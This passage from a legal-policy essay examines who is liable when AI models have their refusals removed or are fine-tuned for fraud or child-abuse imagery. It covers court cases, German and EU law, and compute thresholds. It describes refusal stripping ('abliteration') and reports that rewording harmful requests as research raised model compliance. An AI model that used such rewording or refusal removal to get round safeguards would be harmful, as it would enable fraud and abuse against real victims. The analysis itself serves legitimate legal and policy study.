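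Section 7 does not require a completed fraud. It has no express exemption for researchers, so it might also apply to them. Kim and colleagues deliberately made models that explain fraud to study a risk, and said they would not release the models unless it was scientifically necessary. In England, their defence would be that they designed the models for an experiment, not for use in connection with fraud.

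### Training data as proof of purpose

When a chatbot has had its refusals removed, a prosecutor who wants to prove that someone designed it for fraud could examine its training data, its behaviour, how it was described and how it was used.

The training data would help the maker's defense. A collection of successful scam messages would suggest that the maker planned to improve the model's scams, but the maker had no such collection. Some methods of removing refusals need no training data, so investigators may have none to find.

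The Korean results also show that a court could misjudge training data by how it sounds. The study's general unethical answers would sound terrible if read aloud in court, but training the small model on them changed what it would discuss without making it more informative. Training the same model on court judgments, which sound respectable, made it more useful to criminals. A court should therefore ask what a maker's training examples were likely to teach the model, as well as where they came from and how offensive they are.

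### Comparing the chatbot with its base model

An expert could send the same requests to the base model and the chatbot, and measure separately how often each one answers and how good its work is. Quality is hard to measure when the base model refuses nearly everything, so the expert could instead give both models matching lawful tasks, such as writing a fake bank email for a company that has agreed to test its own staff.

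The figures below are invented. They include a third model that someone fine-tuned from the same base on thousands of real scam messages.

| Invented test result | Base model | Refusal-stripped chatbot | Fraud-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud requests answered | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Quality of matching lawful work, out of 100 | 60 | 58 | 85 |
| Share of requests for violent fiction and security research answered | 50% | 95% | 60% |

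Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough measure of how useful each model is to a fraudster. The base model scores 3, the chatbot about 55 and the fraud-trained model about 81. A prosecutor who presented only these scores could truthfully say that the maker had made the chatbot 18 times as useful for fraud as the base model, even though the maker had not improved its writing. The quality score fell slightly, which is realistic, since *Guardrails Under Test* notes that removing refusals can damage a model's performance.

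The third row is the best evidence of purpose, because whoever trained that model had to choose a skill to improve and chose one that fraudsters need. That choice could still have an innocent explanation if the maker ran tests for companies, so a court would want to see the maker's messages and know who the customers were. Removing the refusals helped novelists and security researchers as well as fraudsters, so it does not show which of them the maker had in mind.

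Chatbots sold to criminals differ from models with refusals removed in their makers' purpose, not in how much harm they can do. In the invented figures, removing the refusals adds 52 points of usefulness to fraudsters, and the extra training adds only about 26 more. The scores for Qwen2 followed a similar pattern. As base models improve, removing refusals may give criminals most of what they want but still be poor evidence that the maker wanted to help them.

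The comparison also depends on how the requests are worded. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study of 27 models in which changing only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A defence expert could make the base model look permissive by phrasing every request as research, and a prosecution expert could make it look strict by stating a harmful purpose. In the same pilot, two models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests.

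Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can help a maker who accidentally removed refusals while training a recipe assistant, because tests should show that the model got clearly better at recipes. For the chatbot, tests would show that the main result was the removal of refusals, which its maker does not deny intending.

### The published description

The description "for unrestricted research" is weak evidence of whether the chatbot was designed for fraud. "Unrestricted" only confirms that the maker removed the refusals, which nobody disputes, and any maker can claim a research purpose. But a seller who promises customers better scam emails has announced a criminal purpose, much as spyware sellers did when they advertised to jealous partners.

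When several people modify a model in turn, no single person's contribution may explain the whole model. Featherless, a company that rents out access to open-weight models, offers an abliterated version of a model fine-tuned for security testing. One developer added the security skill and left the model's refusals in place, another removed the refusals, and a third account uploaded the version that Featherless offers. The company's page describes the model as "intended for research and experimental use in controlled environments", but that may not reflect what any of them intended.

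In the example, the prosecutor would need to show who wrote "for unrestricted research" and when. The phrase is weak evidence for the defence if the chatbot's maker wrote it at release, but it is not evidence of the maker's purpose if a stranger added it to a copy.

### Observed use

Private use is hidden, so an investigator would probably have to count public applications built on the chatbot. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 400, of which 360 are for chat, fiction, documents and security research, and 40 are openly for fraud. Fraud then accounts for 10% of the applications.

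If each fraud application has 50 users on average, because its developer sells it, and each of the others has five, the fraud applications have 2,000 users and the rest have 1,800. Fraud then accounts for about 53% of users, so the result depends on whether the court counts applications or users. Both figures leave out everyone who runs the model privately, including novelists and fraudsters who have no reason to publish an application.

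The difference between 10% and 53% could decide the case under a test of likely use, like the one for drug paraphernalia, but it would matter much less under section 7 of the Fraud Act. Even if most users were fraudsters, the prosecution would still have to prove that the maker knew the chatbot was designed or adapted for fraud, or intended someone to use it that way. Usage figures could help prove that knowledge or intent if the maker saw them and then added features that only the fraudsters had requested.

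A company that runs a model for its customers can have much better records of how they use it than the publisher of a downloadable model, who may honestly not know. The company may hold customers' prompts, payment records and requests for help, which investigators can seize. The operators of a service like EvilTokens therefore risk leaving direct evidence of what their customers were doing.

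## The liability of whoever released the original model

A person who alters a model for crime is often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages. The company that released the original model is usually easy to find and has money, so victims have good reason to sue it, even if it intended no harm. An American lawsuit filed in 2026 may show how far such claims can succeed. The defendants are one company that ran its own model and another that published its model's weights.

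### The class action against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

On 16 March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over Grok in a federal court in California. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that someone the first plaintiff regarded as a friend used AI to turn ordinary photographs, including a yearbook picture, into sexual images, then traded them in group chats for pictures of other children. Police arrested him in December 2025.

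On 7 July, the plaintiffs expanded their case against xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI that month. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that two more plaintiffs joined, one from Wyoming and one from Wisconsin. The Wyoming plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about 11. The amended complaint also added a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion.

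In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, describes two nationwide groups: people whose childhood pictures were altered with Grok, and people whose pictures were altered with apps built on Stability's models. A judge has to approve these groups before the plaintiffs can represent them.

The plaintiffs accuse the companies of negligence, defective design, creating a public nuisance, producing CSAM and benefiting from sex trafficking. The CSAM accusation relies on Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal crimes against children claim $150,000 each instead of proving their losses. None of these claims requires proof that anyone designed a model for abuse.

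### A company's own servers and published weights

The claims fit the two companies very differently, because SpaceXAI ran Grok on its own computers while Stability published weights for others to run.

| Issue | SpaceXAI's service | Stability's published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the images | Grok, on the company's servers | A copy of the model that someone else ran |
| What the company could see | Prompts, photographs and results | Generally nothing |
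| What it could do after release | Change the filters, block users, report crimes | Improve the next version, but not recall the old one |
| Main allegation about design | It promoted sexual content and left out standard safeguards | It removed restrictions that an earlier version had |

The plaintiffs argue that SpaceXAI itself committed the crime. According to the original complaint, a user types a request but does not control how the model builds the picture, so the picture is the model's own creation. The company then allegedly stored it and sent it to the user. If a court accepts this, it need not decide whether the company helped anyone else commit a crime. But the federal offences require a person to act knowingly, and the company can reply that it knew no more about a particular picture than the owner of a self-service photocopier knows about each page copied on it.

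The plaintiffs try to answer this objection with evidence about how Grok was designed and marketed. Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026) says that xAI advertised a "Spicy Mode" and that Grok's standing instructions told it to assume good intent when users mentioned the words "teenage" or "girl". Such an instruction would be much better evidence than a general lack of filters, because someone would have had to think about requests involving young people before writing it. There could still be an innocent reason for it, such as complaints that Grok refused harmless questions about teenagers.

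The case against Stability depends on its successive releases. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports an allegation that the company released the first version of its model knowing that the training data included abuse images. Stability filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for version 2, in November 2022, and users complained. The plaintiffs say the company then dropped the restrictions to win those users back.

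If Stability's internal messages support that account, a jury could find that the company knew of a safer design and rejected it for profit. The public evidence is weaker. Michigan Public cites research that found version 2 was much less popular than the versions before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher share of sexual content. But users had also complained that version 2 was worse at imitating artists, so its unpopularity does not show why Stability changed course. Stability says it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

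The plaintiffs also have to prove which model made which image. The original complaint alleged that the Tennessee perpetrator used a phone app that relied on Grok. The amended complaint adds that the app also relied on Stability's tools. Both can be true, since an app can use several models. SpaceXAI's records might show what Grok produced, but Stability has no such records.

American law requires online companies to report abuse images they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. SpaceXAI allegedly sent one report about the Wyoming plaintiff, included only the original innocent photograph, and ignored investigators' requests for the stepfather's internet address. This claim has no real counterpart for published weights, because a company that never sees its users' pictures has nothing to report.

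### The defences and the state of the case

Neither company appears to have set out its full defence in public. Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and implied that users were mainly responsible for what they asked it to make, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train*. The article is about another class action, filed in August, which accuses the company of training Grok on real abuse images.

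SpaceXAI may respond to this case as it has to related ones. In a suit by four other people, the company asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, where the terms of the social network X require users to sue, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. In July a New York judge refused to delay a similar suit's transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). The argument that X's terms require suing in Texas is much weaker against someone who never used X and whose relative uploaded the photograph.

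No ruling on the claims against SpaceXAI and Stability appears to be public as of early December 2026, and it is unclear whether either company has asked the court to dismiss them. So far the case shows what victims can allege but does not establish what the law requires of a developer.

### Helping someone else commit a crime

If a court decides that the user, not the company, made the images, the plaintiffs or a prosecutor could accuse the company of aiding and abetting. The difficult question is whether a supplier who knows what some customers are doing has helped them deliberately.

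*People v. Lauria* (1967) is the classic American discussion, though the charge was conspiracy. Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A California appeals court threw out the charge, because knowing about a customer's crime is not the same as intending to further it. The court said that a jury could infer intent from knowledge in some situations:

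- The supplier has a stake in the crime, for example by charging criminals inflated prices.
- The goods or services have no legitimate use.
- The amount sold is far greater than any lawful demand, or criminals make up a large share of the business.

The court added that knowledge alone might be enough when the crime is serious, and gave the example of someone who supplies equipment knowing that the buyer will use it to commit such a crime. The remark is relevant here because making CSAM is a serious crime. But the supplier in the court's example knows what a particular buyer plans, while a company that publishes weights knows only that someone will probably misuse them.

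The Supreme Court dealt with that kind of general knowledge in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub shooting sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute, because Islamic State had used their services to recruit and raise money. All nine justices ruled for the companies, holding that liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies had given Islamic State the same service as everyone else and had no special connection with the attack. Failing to remove the group's accounts did not count as participation.

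The Court did not require proof that a helper knew every detail of the crime. It weighed knowledge and assistance together, so very direct help can make up for less knowledge, and vice versa. It also allowed for liability when a company's help is so widespread and systematic that it assists every crime a group commits.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to a base developer's situation, because the manufacturers were several steps away from the criminals. Mexico accused American gunmakers of aiding dealers who sold to traffickers. The gunmakers sold to wholesalers, who supplied the dealers, some of whom broke the law. The Court unanimously dismissed the suit because Mexico had not identified particular dealers that the gunmakers chose to supply while knowing they were breaking the law. It considered the gunmakers' failure to police the dealers to be at most indifference. Mexico also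 pointed to pistols with names and decorations that might attract cartel members, but the Court observed that many lawful buyers like them too.

These decisions protect the developer of a base model because the developer gave everyone the same weights. A developer that read about a harmful derivative would still be protected, as the gunmakers were, unless it then helped that derivative's maker in particular. The Supreme Court reached much the same result for copyright in *Cox*, though under a narrower rule.

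SpaceXAI's position is less secure. The complaint alleges that SpaceXAI sells access to Grok through other companies' apps. An app company is an identified customer that sends requests every day and pays for them. If the plaintiffs can show that SpaceXAI knew a particular app existed to undress people and kept serving it, they will have the evidence that Mexico lacked. If most of the fees from that app came from criminal use, *Lauria* would also support inferring intent.

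### Whether someone else's alteration breaks the chain

A plaintiff can prove negligence without proving intent, by showing that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. A developer would argue that the criminal who altered or misused the model caused the harm instead. Lawyers call such an intervening act a superseding cause.

A defendant cannot escape liability by blaming someone else's crime if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This is the rule in section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow. A caretaker who leaves a client's front door open cannot blame the burglar, because burglary is the reason for locking doors. Likewise, a company that removes a filter against sexual images of children can hardly say that it did not expect a user to make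 such images.

A court must first find a duty, however, and developers have a strong precedent against one. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's video-call app hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a way to lock the app while someone was driving but had not installed it. A California appeals court held that Apple had no duty to install the lock, and that the driver's conduct was too remote from Apple's decision. Stability would rely on this case. The plaintiffs would reply that Stability, unlike Apple, removed a safeguard it had already installed.

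In the product liability case *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a buyer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable. Applied to AI, this rule would protect a developer if someone else removed the refusals it had carefully trained into its model.

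Other states give manufacturers less protection. Tennessee's product liability statute shields a manufacturer from liability for later alterations only if they were unforeseeable. Under California's standard jury instructions, a modification excuses the manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Many models with their refusals removed are openly available, so a developer that publishes weights today would struggle to argue that such changes are extraordinary. Even if the change was foreseeable, the plaintiff still has to prove that the original design was defective, for instance by showing that a practical safer design existed.

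That last step may be the hardest in a case about open weights. The developer could argue that strangers would have removed any safeguard it added. The plaintiff's best answer would be that the developer could have kept some material out of the training data, as Stability did for version 2. If a stranger later added the missing ability, an expert could help show that by comparing the two models.

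New York also allows a claim for failing to warn about a foreseeable modification. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost his hand. The court held that the manufacturer might have had to warn users not to run the machine without the guard. A warning would not stop someone who wants to make abuse images, so this theory would help a business that unknowingly deployed a weakened model much more than it would help the children in these cases.

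Some courts may also doubt that a model is a product, since product liability law developed around physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let claims over a chatbot app's design go forward, treating the app as a product for that purpose. But the app was a finished consumer service. A file of weights that a company gives away resembles a raw material, and American courts have been reluctant to hold suppliers of non-defective raw materials liable for what others build from them.

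### How far Section 230 applies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Online services have used it to defeat many suits over what users post. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case against xAI to test the law's limits.

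The protection depends on who created the information, and the statute counts anyone responsible for it even "in part" as a creator. A user supplied the photograph and the request, but Grok produced the new picture, and the photograph alone was harmless. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. SpaceXAI seems to have a weak defence under that test. It could argue that Grok is a neutral tool that follows instructions, but the neutral tools in earlier cases were things like search boxes and comment forms, which do not generate the content themselves.

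Section 230 covers information from someone else, but the plaintiffs are suing Stability over its own weights and design choices. If Stability argued that the harmful pictures came from others, it would be disputing causation, which would not make the company a host of those pictures.

Recent decisions have also narrowed the protection for hosts. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit let part of a suit against Twitter, now X, go ahead. The surviving claims concern a poorly designed system for reporting abuse and the company's failure to report images once it knew about them (NCOSE, *9th Circuit Court Rules X (Twitter) Does Not Have Full Section 230*, 2025). That ruling binds the court hearing the class action and supports the claim that SpaceXAI sent inadequate reports. In Alabama, Pornhub has failed to end a class action over abuse videos, and a judge refused in May 2025 to let it appeal early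 (Goldman, *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM*, 2025).

Congress made an exception for some trafficking claims, which may be one reason the plaintiffs included one. The Ninth Circuit reads the exception narrowly. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), it required proof that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking and benefited from it. Earning subscription fees from a service that some users abuse would probably not be enough.

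### The German study of criminal liability

The American suit seeks money and changes to the products. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer could go to prison. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars led the analysis of German statutes, using a scenario that two computer scientists wrote to keep the facts realistic.

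In the scenario, a developer builds and publishes a model, a user deliberately asks it for an abuse image, and the model produces one. In the starting version, people download the model and run it in Germany. Its purpose does not involve nudity, its terms of use do not mention abuse images, and it has no feature for sharing or storing pictures. The researchers listed eleven properties that could change, including whether someone had trained the model further, what it was for, whether it moderated content, and whether the developer made money from users' prompts and pictures.

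They concluded that the user is normally the main offender and that the person responsible for the model can be guilty of assisting. German criminal law punishes only individuals, so in a company the person responsible would be its legal representative, not the firm or an ordinary programmer. Assisting requires intent, so a developer who was merely careless is not guilty of it, though an American jury might award damages against them.

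In German law, intent includes what lawyers call conditional intent, which means recognising that a crime may well follow and accepting it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that several facts can affect whether a developer had it:

- the developer's technical expertise;
- the purpose of the model;
- the type of image it generates;
- the quality of its content moderation;
- features that make it easier to share the results.

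An expert who understands how people misuse image models will find it harder to deny recognising the risk than an amateur who never thought about it. A sharing feature matters because it can help a user commit the further offence of distributing the image.

If courts applied conditional intent literally, almost every publisher of an image generator could be a criminal, since everyone in the field knows that some users will misuse these models. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has limited this risk in cases about ordinary business services. A supplier who merely thinks a customer might commit a crime is normally not guilty of assisting. The supplier can be guilty, however, if they know that the customer's only aim is criminal, or see such a high risk that continuing amounts to siding with an obvious offender. These exceptions cover someone who trains an adapter for members of an offender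 forum, but clearly not a developer with millions of unknown users.

The study is a careful reading of the law by people who would bring such cases, so it is useful to a developer deciding what to build, but it can't show what a court would do. The facts it varied interact, and a judge would weigh them together. For example, good moderation might protect a developer from liability if the model was made for nude pictures of adults, but it would hardly matter if the model makes furniture catalogues.

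### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act makes the "provider" of a general-purpose model responsible for technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

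Engineers measure computing in arithmetic operations, and they commonly estimate that training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a base model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 7.2 × 10²³. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

| Modification of the same base model | Training text | Operations | Share of the threshold |
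|---|---|---|---|
| Large further training | 6 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | 120% |
| Training on a company's own documents | 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02% |
| Small adapter for scam messages | 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0002% |

Only the first modifier becomes a provider. The maker of the scam adapter could train 500,000 such adapters before reaching the threshold. The adapter's real share is even smaller than the figure in the table, because training an adapter takes fewer operations than training all the weights.

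If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original took, the Commission instead uses a third of 10²³ operations, the level at which it presumes a model to be general-purpose. For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵. Training the scam adapter takes far less computing than either figure.

The abuse-image adapter would fall below the threshold by a similar margin. Stability reported that it trained early versions of Stable Diffusion for about 150,000 hours of chip time, so the threshold would be a third of that, or 50,000 hours. Even if the home computer in the Oxford deepfake study were as fast as one of those chips, someone would have to repeat its 15-minute training run 200,000 times to reach it. Some methods of removing a chatbot's refusals edit the weights directly and need almost no training.

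The Commission based the threshold on computing because it wanted a simple measure of whether someone had, in effect, built a new model. The amount of computing used is a reasonable measure of how much general ability a developer has added, but it predicts danger poorly because a few thousand well-chosen examples can redirect abilities the model gained in its original training. When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifiers to reach the threshold.

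An adapter below the threshold can still be illegal, because national criminal law and the EU's ban on systems for making abuse images apply to it. Exceeding the threshold would mainly create paperwork, limited to the modification. The guidelines therefore leave criminal adapters to other laws, which is sensible as long as nobody mistakes the threshold for a test of who is to blame.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made more ambitious use of a computing threshold. Someone who fine-tuned a very large model would have taken over responsibility for it only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer would have kept some duties relating to the derivative, even if it was a cheap, harmful adapter. The European guidelines do not transfer responsibility for such an adapter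 to anyone.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who must pay when a defective product injures someone. It expressly counts software as a product, and member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who became ill after discovering abuse images of themselves could have a claim if they could prove that a defect caused the harm.

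Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. The original manufacturer can argue that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. These two defences divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, which suits fine-tuned models much better than counting operations. A stranger whose adapter adds a dangerous ability should be liable for it. But if the base model already had the ability and the adapter only changed its artistic style, the base developer may have to explain why the ability was there.

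A third party's crime does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. A court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use when it decides whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this to deliberate crime against someone who never used the product.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". This protects even a careless hobbyist who posts a model for free, but probably not a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers. Not every open-weight model counts as free software, which users must be able to use, change and share freely. Stability's licence, for example, requires businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to pay. If a company builds a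 hobbyist's model into a commercial product, the company, not the hobbyist, is responsible for defects.

The exclusion therefore tends to spare the people who make most adapters. Many of these people would be impossible to find or unable to pay anyway, so victims lose less from the exclusion than it might seem.

### Proposals for sharing responsibility

In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose adding a second step to the compute test. A modification would also be substantial if it introduced a new risk or greatly increased an existing one. The modifier would have to check for this by thinking through the likely consequences. Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive to use the same definition of substantial modification, so that whoever becomes a provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under the Directive.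 Base developers and modifiers would share test results and documents, an arrangement the paper calls federated compliance.

This proposal would cover the small adapter that the one-third rule misses. It works best between companies with contracts and reputations to protect, such as a bank that fine-tunes a supplier's model. An offender who trains an adapter for a dark web forum will not assess its consequences, so a court could only apply the test afterwards. A criminal design test already serves that purpose, with heavier penalties.

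Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung place more responsibility on the base developer in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (*European Journal of Risk Regulation*, 2025). They note that modifiers are numerous, varied and hard to supervise, so direct duties on all of them would be expensive to enforce and could discourage useful work. They expect that governments will need to require base developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. They would regulate modifiers directly only where a modifier could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also suggest voluntary guidance and clearer tort law.

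A base developer that offers fine-tuning through its own servers can inspect the training data and refuse suspicious jobs. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control, so a strict duty to prevent harmful modification could effectively bar it from publishing them.

Defenders of open release object to holding the original developer liable for misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that regulators should ask how much risk open weights add beyond what people can already do with private models, search engines and older software. It found that most research on misuse had not answered this question. It also stresses the benefits of open weights, including independent safety research and competition with a few large companies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to SB 1047 in *Fortune*,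 writing that a developer can't predict every use of its model.

These objections are strongest for language models, where fraudsters have many alternatives, and weaker for abuse images. Kapoor and colleagues considered the evidence of added risk comparatively good for abuse images, because offenders can run open image models privately and adapt them to particular children. A duty limited to known, severe and testable misuse would also answer much of Li's complaint. A developer can't foresee everything, but after the last few years every company has reason to expect that people will try to make sexual images with an image generator.

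It seems better to judge base developers by whether they took reasonable precautions before release, and modifiers by what they changed and why. Baroness Kidron's defeated amendment in Britain took this approach to base developers. Strict liability for every harmful derivative would hold a developer responsible for changes it could neither foresee nor prevent, and complete immunity would give it no reason to filter its training data.

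### What a design test leaves to each party

A design test hardly affects the base developer, since releasing a model carelessly is not the same as designing it for crime. Any duty to be careful has to come from negligence law, product liability or regulation. It is reasonable to leave carelessness to those rules, because prison is a harsh penalty for a manager who chose the wrong filter. But a country whose only rule is a design offence has done nothing about careless releases.

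These tests work best for the person who modifies the model, because people fine-tune for a purpose and often leave evidence of it. Someone who weakens a model's refusals by accident has not designed a tool for crime, though a business customer who suffers a loss might have a claim over a defective product. When several people modify a model in turn, each should be responsible only for their own change and for what they knew about the earlier ones.

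Hosts need a rule that ties liability to what they know, because they store thousands of files they have not examined. Both of Britain's 2026 offences include one. In the United States, Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, but it leaves states much less freedom to punish hosts. A federal judge blocked a Tennessee law in *Backpage.com v. Cooper* (2013), partly because it would have punished websites for advertisements other people had written. A model-sharing site could raise the same objection if Tennessee charged it under the 2025 Act for an adapter a stranger had uploaded. The objection would be much weaker for a site that ran the adapter and delivered the pictures, since the site would be helping to create them.

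In some places, a design test lets prosecutors also charge users with possessing an unlawful tool. If someone misuses an ordinary model, prosecutors still have to charge them with making the images or committing the fraud.
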